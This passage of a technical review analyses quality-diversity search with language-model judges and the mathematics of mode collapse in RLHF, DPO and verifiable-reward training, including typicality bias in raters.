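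Smith's own experiments weaken the argument further. His system required the model to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. He removed these parts in turn and compared each version with independent attempts by the same model without feedback. After 15 rounds, the full system averaged 0.794 on the search's own score. The best of 15 independent attempts would be expected to reach 0.846, using about a seventh of the tokens. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent attempts. The only version that clearly beat them used a minimal prompt containing the problem, the interface, a baseline program and the last attempt.

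Detailed feedback seemed to help in one comparison. Without the hypothesis-and-prediction steps, a loop given results for each test case averaged 0.861, compared with 0.823 for a loop given only a total. But the loop given results for each test case did no better than independent attempts with the same prompt.

Fifteen independent attempts amount to fifteen islands with one program each and no migration, so their success is no reason to abandon separate populations. Smith concludes that the designers of AlphaEvolve and similar systems were right to rely on populations and outside selection, but he did not test islands themselves. A CodeEvolve set-up with six islands produced the program with the study's highest score on real data, 0.882, but two more runs of the same set-up produced programs that scored 0.805 and 0.702. All of these results come from one task and one model, GLM-4.7.

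### Admitting only what differs from its neighbours

A search can also filter candidates for novelty before they enter the archive. ShinkaEvolve does this for programs. Smith describes its method as rejection sampling on code novelty, which means it discards a proposal that isn't new enough and draws another. He credits the system with state-of-the-art solutions on several tasks from as few as 150 samples. The system also saves samples in other ways, so this figure doesn't show how much the filter contributes.

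Ishida, Makino and Sugiura (2026), in *QD-Rec*, have a language model decide what counts as new. Their system recommends items from a fixed pool, such as companies that Disney might buy, and writes a reason for each. For every candidate it follows these steps:

1. Choose an item that looks promising or is unlike those already in the archive.
2. Have the proposer write a reason for choosing it, with three archived recommendations in the prompt as examples.
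3. Have the judge score the recommendation from 0 to 10.
4. Find the three most similar recommendations in the archive by comparing embeddings.
5. Ask the judge whether the new one is novel compared with those three. If it is, add it.
6. If it isn't, ask the judge which is better, the new recommendation or its single nearest neighbour, and keep the winner.

If the archive already contains a proposal for Disney to buy a toy maker to sell film merchandise, a proposal to buy a doll maker for the same purpose would probably fail the novelty check and have to beat the existing proposal to enter. A proposal to buy a game studio for its animation technology would probably enter at once. Nobody has to define "merchandise" or "technology" as a category first, and the archive can grow as long as the judge keeps judging some proposals to be new.

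Ishida and colleagues ran 1,000 evaluations for each of eight settings. The archive grew throughout, but semantic diversity, measured as mean pairwise distance, changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. They suggest that later entries were distinct recommendations within the region the archive already covered.

The curve may be flat partly because it plots mean pairwise distance, which can stay the same as a set grows. Four completely unrelated ideas have a mean distance of 1, and so do 44. A flat curve therefore doesn't prove that the judge was admitting near-duplicates. The team also divided a two-dimensional map of the embeddings into 625 cells. For Disney, an average of 214 recommendations occupied about 163 cells, so most of them were at least somewhat apart. For one researcher's reading list, 730 recommendations occupied about 275 cells, which suggests more crowding.

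The same novelty check was much stricter in some settings than in others. With the stronger proposer, the final archive held 82 customers for an online course but 789 papers for a start-up researcher, so the check can't have rejected many papers. The papers may have been more varied, but the two cases aren't directly comparable because a yes-or-no question to a model has no fixed threshold.

Admitting any novel candidate, whatever its score, also lets in weak ones. The Disney archive averaged only 2.9 out of 10. The team accepts this because a modest idea can lead to a better one. The paper presents the system's ability to recommend one item for several reasons as the source of open-ended variety, yet no final archive contained the same item twice. The rule for choosing items favoured those unlike anything already archived, so the search had little chance to find a second reason for the same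 item.

The experiments don't isolate what the novelty check adds, because all three versions of the system used it. The team did compare them with two simpler methods that lacked the check, using children's books that a real reader had rated from 1 to 5. The books in the three versions' archives averaged above 4, compared with 3.3 to 3.7 for the simpler methods. But the three versions had access to up to 1,000 of the reader's ratings during the search, while the simpler methods had access to none.

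### Learned and proposed axes

*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* learns a grid's axes from people's judgements of similarity, so a designer doesn't have to specify them. For instance, readers could look at three stories at a time and say which two are most alike. A model can then learn to place stories in a space where those two are closer to each other than to the third, and the dimensions of that space can serve as descriptors. These axes can capture differences that readers notice but would struggle to name. But a learned dimension has no label, so it may be hard to tell what the search is varying.

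A language model can instead propose descriptors in code, which people can read. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, 2026) uses GPT-4o to set up a search for robot movements from a plain description of the task, such as opening a drawer. The model writes one function that checks whether a movement succeeded and three alternative fitness functions that score progress towards success. It also lists quantities to measure and moments to measure them, and the program pairs every quantity with every moment to make the descriptors. For example, pairing "the gripper's position" with "first contact with the object" describes where the robot touches the object. The model writes each list in one reply to avoid repeats.

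After a short trial of each fitness function, the program keeps the one that led to the most successful movements. The main search then maintains a separate grid for every descriptor and tries to place each new movement in all of them. Five descriptors with ten bins each need only 50 cells, instead of the 100,000 in a single combined grid. However, separate grids don't require the search to cover combinations of descriptors. In the lighthouse example, a happy romance and a tragic horror story would fill both cells for genre and both cells for ending, so the search could fill every cell without producing a tragic romance.

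Garrabé and colleagues tested the method in simulation on four tasks, five times each. On average, it found more successful movements than a search with a single set of functions written by the model. It also did better than a search with functions written by experts. The experts' descriptors distinguished finished movements well but did little to help the search find its first successes. The team expects the experts' version to cover more kinds of movement in runs longer than the 50 generations they used. So a descriptor that gets a search started may differ from one that describes what people want to vary.

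*SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed axes with groups that change as the search proceeds. Before writing a program, the model describes its strategy in words. The system embeds these descriptions and sorts them into five clusters, which it recalculates every generation. The next prompt includes one strategy from the parent's cluster and one from another cluster chosen at random. Where possible, the system picks strategies whose programs solve test cases that the parent fails. Every ten generations, a model also reads all the strategies and their scores and lists the approaches that have stopped improving and those the search has neglected.

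This approach deals with a weakness of edit distance, which can be large even between two long programs that use the same strategy. But it depends on an accurate description, and a model can describe one method and then code another. Adding it to existing systems raised scores by an average of 20.6% on four computer-systems tasks. Those scores reflect the quality of the best programs and don't directly measure how varied the programs were.

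### Picking the better of two

When a candidate in QD-Rec is not novel, the judge compares it with its nearest neighbour and must pick one of the two. The program shuffles them, hides their scores and doesn't tell the judge which is new.

Asking the judge which of two texts is better helps when scores bunch together. The difference between scores of 0.996 and 0.998 may mean little, but a direct comparison could still be useful. Comparison also prevents one lucky score from protecting a text for the rest of the search. In the lighthouse archive, the overrated happy romance stayed because every challenger had to beat its score of 0.9. Under a comparison rule, the judge would assess the romance again alongside each challenger and could detect faults it had missed. This doesn't help if the judge consistently prefers that kind of story, since the preference will affect comparisons too.

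One drawback of comparing texts is that the judge picks the better one without measuring how much better it is. A search can't add up comparisons to get a QD score, and QD-Rec still needs a score for every candidate to learn which items are promising. A candidate that fails the novelty check therefore needs three calls to the judge instead of one. Ranking a whole population would take far more calls, since 20 candidates form 190 pairs. Comparing each candidate only with its nearest neighbour avoids most of those calls.

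Repeated comparisons can also eliminate good candidates. The judge might prefer B to A, C to B and then A to C, sending the search in a circle. Fixed scores avoid this because a cell's score can only rise. Random errors also add up. If the judge picks the better text 80% of the time, an excellent text has only about an 11% chance of surviving ten weaker challengers in a row. The team didn't test a version that used the judge's scores for this step, so it is unclear whether the benefits outweigh these losses.

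## Why does maximising a judged reward concentrate a model on few answers?

An archive can hold a good horror story even if the judge prefers romances, because the two stories occupy different cells. Reinforcement learning on a judged reward doesn't separate answers this way, so all possible answers to a prompt compete for shares of the same total probability. Often only the KL penalty stops the highest-scoring answer from taking all of it. How narrow the model's range of answers becomes depends on which distribution maximises the training objective and how close training gets to that distribution.

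### The objective and its optimum

For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives the answer y. Let π_ref(y) be the probability of the same answer under the reference model, from which training starts, and let R(y) be the answer's reward. RLHF usually maximises

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over answers drawn from π, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]. It equals 0 when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as training moves probability to answers that the reference model rarely gives.

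*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that, without the penalty, even a slight majority preference can lead a model to give only one answer. If 51% of raters prefer answer A and 49% prefer B, an accurate reward model gives A a slightly higher reward, so the average reward is highest when the model always answers A.

With the penalty, the optimum is

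π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a derivation that comes down to three steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
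2. Substitute this into J(π). The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).
3. The term β log Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so J(π) is highest when π = π*.

Dividing the optimum for one answer by the optimum for another removes Z:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · exp((R(A) − R(B))/β)

So how often the optimal model gives A rather than B depends only on how often the reference model did and on the reward difference between A and B divided by β.

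### When raters disagree

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a rater prefers A to B is exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))), where R is the reward. If 60% of raters prefer A, then exp(R(A) − R(B)) must be 60/40, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often. With β = 1, the optimal model gives A 1.5 times as often as B, which reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. With β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times larger, so the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the optimal model gives A 98% of the time. The same calculation for other splits gives the following shares for A.

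| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) claims on this basis that RLHF overrepresents majority preferences. It proves that if a share p of raters prefers an answer y to its only alternative, the optimal policy gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β). The paper gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so p is raised to a power between 10 and 100.

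Their example is a survey question about the best way to reduce income inequality, where 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability and β = 0.1, their formula for several answers gives the minimum wage a probability of about 99.996%. Even if the reward model represents all four groups accurately, the optimal model will almost never give the other three answers.

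The amplification applies to any small, consistent preference, including one for familiar wording if raters have it. At β = 0.1, a 51/49 preference produces only a 60/40 split, and a 55/45 preference produces 88/12. The effect on near-ties is therefore weaker than Slocum and colleagues suggest. They write that when a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal model would choose one of them nearly all of the time. For a 51/49 preference, that would require a β close to 0.01.

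The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because the two affect the optimum only through the ratio R(y)/β. Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The powers of 10 and 100 apply when the reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a gap of ln 1.5 means a 60/40 preference. Rescaling the scores before training changes the exponent.

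Some amplification of the majority preference may be desirable. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in a widely used preference dataset and note that much of it is probably random error. If most raters correctly prefer the accurate answer and the rest misread the question, a model that matched the split in their votes would reproduce the mistakes, while favouring the majority would remove them. However, the formula does not distinguish mistakes from real differences of opinion.

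Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty because its single coefficient, β, controls two effects. The term −β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals β times the entropy of π, which rewards variety, plus β times the average of log π_ref(y), which rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. A developer who lowers β to let the model move further from the reference also lowers the reward for variety, and removing the penalty makes the concentration complete. Some later training methods give the two effects separate coefficients.

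### When the answers are equally good

With a verifiable reward, every correct answer usually gets 1 and every wrong answer 0. If A and B are both correct, their reward gap is 0, so the exponential factor is 1. If the reference model splits probability 90/10 between them, the optimal model does too, at any β. Weakening the penalty lets the model move further from the reference, but no term in the objective favours moving probability from A to B.

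B can still become more common by taking probability from wrong answers. Suppose the reference model gives A 45% of the time, B 5% and wrong answers 50%. At β = 0.1, the optimal model gives A about 90% of the time and B about 10%, and almost never gives a wrong answer. B's share has doubled, but A is still nine times as common.

In this case, the optimal model keeps the reference model's imbalance among correct answers, so its correct answers are exactly as varied as the reference model's. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a failure because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. Whether the objective is "designed to mode collapse" here depends on whether one expects training to spread out a model's answers or only to avoid narrowing them.

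Equal rewards may also help explain how a model's wording can stay varied while its meaning narrows, as in the stories from Olmo 3. If a reward model scores ten phrasings of one joke about equally, the optimum keeps all ten in their original proportions, but a slightly lower score can remove another joke almost entirely.

When the rewards and the reference probabilities both differ, β determines which matters more. Suppose the reference model splits 90/10 in favour of A, but 60% of raters prefer B. At β = 1, the optimal model gives B only 14% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives B 87% of the time. The two answers are equally likely near β = 0.18, and both are common only in a narrow range around that value. The model concentrates on A above that range and on B below it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this effect in a simulation with 100 possible answers. They predicted from the rewards and reference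 probabilities alone that the preferred answer would switch at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term preference collapse for the extreme case where a tuned model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. They focus on the reference model as the cause, and set β = 1 in most of their theory. At that value, the optimal model matches the raters' preferences exactly if the reference model gives every answer equal probability, and distorts them otherwise. For example, if raters are evenly split between answers A and B but the reference model gives A 99% of the time, the optimal model does too. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family doesn't remove the distortion, because the reference probabilities still multiply the result.

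To check whether reference models are this uneven in practice, the team generated two answers to each prompt with OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B and compared their probabilities. In most pairs, one answer had nearly all of the combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. The team suspects that length is part of the cause, because each additional token lowers an answer's probability.

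That measurement compares the probabilities of exact strings, so it is weak evidence about opinions. Two long answers that take the same side can differ in probability by a factor of a million because one is 50 tokens longer. An opinion can also be phrased in many ways, and its total probability is the sum over all of them. One particular answer in favour of a policy could therefore be a million times as likely as one particular answer against it, even if the model argues for each side half of the time.

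### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

The reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over answers from the model in training, while the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over answers from the reference model. Textbooks call the reverse version mode-seeking and the forward version mass-covering. For example, when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, minimising the reverse divergence tends to place the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward divergence stretches it over both. Some researchers have therefore used a forward penalty to try to keep a model's answers diverse.

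GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the bell-curve intuition doesn't carry over. A single bell curve can't match two peaks, but a language model is flexible enough to do so, and then minimising either divergence can recover both. The fitting problem also has a fixed target, whereas in reinforcement learning the choice of penalty changes the optimum itself. With a forward penalty, it becomes

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

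where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with the same reward have the same denominator, so a 90/10 reference again leads to a 90/10 optimum.

With unequal rewards, a forward penalty also lets the preferred answer dominate as β falls, but much more gradually. For the 60/40 raters and an even reference, the formulas give the less popular answer B these shares:

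| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 11% |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 4 × 10^17 | 1.2% |

As β shrinks, B's share falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty and exponentially under the reverse one. At β = 0.01, someone who drew 100 answers would probably see B once with the forward penalty and never with the reverse one. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the same β need not constrain the model equally under both penalties. Still, the direction of the penalty can affect how concentrated the model becomes, though neither direction prevents concentration.

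The abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* changed on this point between versions. The first version, from October 2025, said that coverage depends primarily on factors other than the type of KL divergence, such as the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities. The 2026 conference version calls the penalty's role "more nuanced" and lists its type among the factors that jointly define the optimum, which fits the table better. It also replaces "unimodal" with the looser statement that the probability concentrates on a single high-reward region.

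The main conclusion did not weaken, though. Both abstracts say that common settings "tend to" specify such an optimum, and the later one still concludes that the objective by construction makes diversity collapse, whatever algorithm optimises it. When rewards are equal, that conclusion holds only if the reference model already favours some answers over others.

### Does keeping every answer possible prevent collapse?

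Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, claim the opposite, that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse. They train one model to write faulty steps of mathematical reasoning and another to detect them, and they want the first model to keep producing varied errors. Their proof uses the same optimum. The exponential is always positive, so any answer y to which the reference model gives a positive probability, π_ref(y), also has a positive probability at the optimum. They conclude that the model can't collapse to a single answer or a small set.

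The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. With an 80/20 preference and β = 0.1, the less popular answer has a probability of about one in a million, so someone who drew 1,000 answers would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. With a 60/40 preference and β = 0.01, a computer drawing a billion answers per second would take about 13 years, on average, to produce the less popular one.

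Giving every answer a positive probability also doesn't distinguish a varied model from a collapsed one. Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token a probability above 0 (apart from rounding), with or without a KL penalty. The chat model that answered California 95% of the time presumably gave all 50 states some probability. Whether a model has collapsed, in the sense that a few answers take most of the probability, depends on how large the other probabilities are.

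Juneja and colleagues note after their proof that the optimum concentrates near the highest-scoring answers as the penalty's coefficient approaches 0. Their result still shows that the penalty matters, because without it the optimum can be a single answer. A strong enough penalty keeps the model close to the reference and preserves whatever variety the reference has, but it also lowers the reward.

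### Updates that favour what is already likely

Training changes a model in many small updates, and developers usually stop before the model reaches the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that the updates themselves cause collapse, because the expected reward weights each answer by its current probability.

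They analyse a simplified model with one adjustable score per answer, which a softmax turns into probabilities. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Gradient ascent on the expected reward changes each answer's score at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The logarithm of the ratio π(A)/π(B) therefore changes at the rate

π(A) · advantage(A) − π(B) · advantage(B)

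Suppose a model gives A 45% of the time, B 5% and wrong answers 50%, and the reward is 1 for A or B and 0 for a wrong answer. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. But one update with a step size of 1 raises A's logit by 0.225 and B's by only 0.025, because the model gives A nine times as often. A is then about 11 times as likely as B, which makes the next update even more uneven. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the ratio would still be nine.

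The formula does not fully support Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or optimisation algorithm. If every answer has the same reward, all the advantages are 0 and the probabilities don't change. In the example, the drift slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the advantages of A and B shrink. The result also depends on the update rule. Under natural gradient ascent, a standard alternative, the log-ratio changes at a rate equal to the difference in reward, so two equally good answers would keep their ratio.

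A KL penalty also changes the result, because the objective is no longer the expected reward alone. GX-Chen and colleagues show that each exact gradient step on the penalised objective also reduces KL(π ‖ π*). In the simplified model, the pressure towards likely answers and the penalty balance at the optimum. Sinha and colleagues say that the penalty opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. Their argument is strongest when β is very small or the penalty is absent.

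Real updates also depend on chance, because they use a sample of answers. If B has a probability of 5%, about 44% of batches of 16 answers will contain no B, and updates from those batches can reinforce A but not B. Other batches will overrepresent B. Once an answer is rare enough to be missing from most batches, the model has little chance to recover it.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues points to such an effect. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was in the correct format. They repeated the training with several values of β and random seeds. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, in most cases 1, which the model had favoured before training.

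Since both numbers have the same reward, the optimal model would keep the original model's ratio of 2s to 1s. This explains why training didn't even out the two numbers, but not why nearly every run lost one of them. Unless the original model almost never produced 2, the runs became narrower than the optimum. Any run that settled on 2 must have moved away from the optimum, because 2 was the less likely answer at the start.

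Sinha and colleagues saw something similar on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded peaks. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. Even with an entropy bonus, GRPO put most of its probability on a single peak. The rewards don't explain why it favoured that peak, but the peaks were at different distances from the starting point, so some may have been easier to find or reachable by more routes.

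### Strategy collapse under verifiable rewards

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) examine a more damaging form of narrowing. When they trained Qwen and Phi models on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly. This happened with GRPO, the related algorithms DAPO and GSPO, and versions of GRPO with a penalty based on KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL). Before accuracy fell, the models had lost access to distinct ways of solving problems.

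The team defines a strategy by how answers respond to training. Two answers belong to the same strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond similarly to updates on other answers. This definition ignores meaning, so the team checked it on correct solutions to mathematics problems from MATH-500. A language model labelled each solution's method. Solutions with the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions with different methods.

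The explanation for the fall in accuracy combines two theorems. The first is that, while accuracy stays above 0 and below 1, training with GRPO, DAPO or GSPO will with high probability concentrate nearly all of the model's probability for a problem on one strategy. It assumes a small learning rate and long answers, within limits that the team says match standard practice. The second gives a minimum number of usable strategies that a model needs across a set of problems to reach a given accuracy. If training keeps removing strategies, the model eventually has fewer than this minimum and its accuracy falls.

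The minimum holds only up to an unspecified constant, so it can't predict when a particular run will fail. The team tested it on models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, and all exceeded the estimated bound. That is consistent with the theorem, but any working model would easily exceed a low estimate. The concentration result is also probabilistic, and the team expects some runs not to collapse.

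A third theorem is that a fixed KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty can't prevent concentration if the gap in reward between the two best strategies is large enough relative to β. For KL, this follows from the ratio formula. If there are two strategies and the reference model gives them equal probability, the better one gets 99% of the probability when the gap divided by β reaches ln 99, or about 4.6, so at β = 0.01 a gap of 0.046 is enough.

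Even when all correct answers score 1, strategies can differ in average reward because some succeed more often than others. Suppose algebra solves a problem in 90% of attempts and geometry in 85%, and the model uses both equally often before training. If training can only make a whole strategy more or less likely, the gap in average reward is 0.05, and at β = 0.01 the optimum uses algebra 99.3% of the time.

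If training can instead adjust every answer separately, it can remove the failed attempts and keep the successful ones of both kinds. The optimum then uses algebra only 51% of the time, which is algebra's share of the reference model's correct answers. So the concentration that the formula predicts depends heavily on whether the model can learn to tell good attempts from bad ones within a strategy. Huang and colleagues' theorem treats each strategy as a unit, which fits their finding that solutions with the same method tend to become more or less likely together.

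The fall in accuracy itself must come from the training process. With a small β, the optimal model would get nearly all the available reward on the training problems, so a model that suddenly starts failing is moving away from the optimum.

### DPO and the same optimum

DPO, which trains directly on the preference pairs, starts from the same formula. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, one can solve the optimum for the reward, as in the first step of the derivation, and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry model. The term β log Z is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels. The probability that a rater prefers A to B becomes

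σ(β · log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). DPO adjusts π to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible under this formula.

With unlimited comparisons and a perfectly flexible model, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. For the 60/40 raters, an even reference and β = 0.1, DPO's loss is lowest when σ(0.1 · log(π(A)/π(B))) = 0.6, which again makes A about 58 times as likely as B. Slocum and colleagues' result about majority preferences therefore also applies to DPO.

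Real datasets often contain only one judgement of each pair. If the single rater chose A, the data show a 100/0 preference, and at any β the loss keeps falling as the ratio of A's probability to B's grows, so no finite ratio is optimal for that pair. In practice, early stopping and the influence of other pairs limit the ratio, but DPO can still become more concentrated than the formula predicts from the population's preferences.

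DPO's loss also doesn't determine which answers gain the probability that others lose. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits each update into a part that raises the probability of the preferred answer and a part that lowers that of the rejected one. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) finds that the loss lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones. Suppose a preferred and a rejected answer both start at 10%, and training lowers them to 5% and 1%. The ratio between them has risen from 1 to 5, so the loss is lower, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that no rater compared. Those answers could be varied, repetitive or nonsensical.

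*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, raised the question of whether a slight drop in performance during training was a sign of over-optimisation, where a model fits its training signal so closely that real quality falls. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that DPO's KL term is not enough to prevent over-optimisation when the comparisons are limited to a fixed dataset.

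*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that a model did significantly worse on tests of commonsense and mathematics after DPO on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, even though the tests had little to do with the preference data. The paper attributes the decline to a failure of the KL penalty. Because the tests measured skill rather than variety, they show that DPO can move a model away from its reference in unintended ways, but not that its answers became more alike.

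## Do human raters and model judges prefer familiar text?

When two answers earn the same reward, the optimal model produces them in the same proportions as the reference model. But raters may not produce exact ties. If they slightly prefer the more familiar-sounding answer, a reward model will learn that preference and training will amplify it, as it would any other small preference. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters do have this typicality bias and that it plays a central role in mode collapse.

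The idea that raters prefer familiar text comes from cognitive psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process. They also think less critically about information that fits what they already believe. A rater who has heard something like the joke about coffee getting mugged might therefore prefer it to a fresher joke that describes cold brew as coffee on a gap year.

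### From a slight lean to a narrow model

Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer y as

R(y) = R_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y) + ε

where R_true(y) is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The log probability under a base model stands in for familiarity, because a base model learns from a huge amount of text which continuations are usual. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer and cancels.

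Substituting this reward into the optimum from the previous section gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((R_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y))/β) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(R_true(y)/β)

If A and B are equally useful, the last factor is the same for both, and the ratio of their probabilities is the reference ratio raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that power is 6. A reference model that splits 60/40 between A and B has a ratio of 1.5. Since 1.5⁶ is about 11.4, the optimal model splits about 92/8, compared with 60/40 without the bias.

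The effect is stronger with more possible answers. Suppose the reference model produces one joke 19% of the time and nine others 9% of the time each, and all ten are equally funny. At the same α and β, the optimal model produces the first joke 91% of the time and each of the others about 1% of the time.

The bias itself is small in these examples. Between A and B it creates a reward gap of 0.5 · ln 1.5, or about 0.2, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that 55% of raters prefer A. Most of the collapse comes from the low value of β. At β = 1, the same raters would move the model only from 60/40 to 65/35. Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as more fundamental than the algorithmic causes that others had proposed, since it could cause collapse even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. That is correct but incomplete, because how far the model collapses still depends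 on the penalty.

The derivation also uses the same model as the reference for the penalty and as the measure of familiarity. In practice, reinforcement learning often starts from a supervised fine-tuned model. The optimum is then proportional to the base model's distribution raised to the power α/β, multiplied by the fine-tuned model's distribution. It still favours familiar text, but it isn't simply a sharpened version of either distribution.

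### The test on HelpSteer

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed each answer's average log probability per token under two base models. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in log probability. The coefficient on that difference is their estimate of α. In a second analysis, they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for the difference in correctness.

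| Base model | Pairs | α | Odds of the higher rating, per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | equal correctness | 0.57 | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | equal correctness | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | all, adjusted | 0.46 | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | all, adjusted | 0.49 | 1.83 |

The standard errors are between 0.05 and 0.07, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among pairs of equally correct answers, an answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated higher.

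These estimates can't go straight into the formula, although they look close to the 0.5 in the worked example, because the formula uses the log probability of a whole answer and the regression used the average per token. If two answers are each 200 tokens long and one is more predictable by 0.6 per token, roughly one standard deviation in the equal-correctness pairs, their total log probabilities differ by 120. The regression implies a reward gap of 0.34 between them. Multiplying 120 by 0.57 would instead give a gap of 68, and essentially every rater would prefer the more predictable answer. For answers of this length, the α in the formula would be about 0.003, and the power at β = 0.1 would be about 1.03.

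Even so, a reward gap of 0.34 at β = 0.1 raises the odds of the more predictable answer over its rival to about 30 times what they were in the reference model. This figure is uncertain too, because people rated the answers separately on a scale and the regression used only which rating was higher. Its coefficients therefore need not match the scale of a trained reward model's scores.

The formula also makes the odd prediction that raters strongly prefer short answers, because longer answers have lower total probabilities. Averaging per token removes this prediction, but then the optimum is no longer a simple power of the reference probability.

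Zhang and colleagues ran a broader check with five smaller base models and four preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The lowest figure is within sampling error of the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was weakest on a dataset of human judgements of summaries. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the judgements, agreement was 57.5% to 60.2%, so the pattern isn't limited to human raters. However, this check did not match the answers on correctness, and a base model that has learned facts and grammar should give better answers a higher probability on average, even if no rater has a bias.

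### Bias or quality?

The same objection applies, in a weaker form, to the HelpSteer result. One of two equally correct answers may be clearer, better organised or closer to what the person asked for, and the clearer one may be easier for a base model to predict. A rater who prefers it for its clarity is responding to quality, but the regression would count that preference as part of α. Coarse ratings make this worse, because two answers with the same correctness score can still differ in how correct they are.

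Some of the preference for typical text may also be reasonable. A conventional toast may be best for someone who wants only one for a wedding. The preference becomes harmful when thousands of people ask for a toast, or one person asks for ten, because the results are too similar. A rater who sees only two answers at a time cannot account for this.

A cleaner test would hold the content fixed and change only its familiarity. For example, researchers could show half of the raters a joke several times during an unrelated task, then ask all of them to compare it with another joke. A second group would do the same with the jokes' roles reversed. Everyone would compare the same two texts, so a difference in preference could only come from exposure. This would test whether familiarity affects preference, but not whether a base model's probabilities measure that effect. To test that, researchers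 could write pairs of answers that make the same points at the same length, one in stock phrases and the other in less usual wording, and have separate raters confirm that the two are equally clear.

Jokes and stories would be the most useful material for measuring the bias, because Zhang and colleagues expect it to matter most where many answers are equally good. HelpSteer's correctness ratings suit factual questions better, and the published estimates don't separate creative prompts from the rest. The data make it likely that raters favour predictable text to some degree, but the size of the bias in creative writing is unknown.

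### Scores for answers that people like equally

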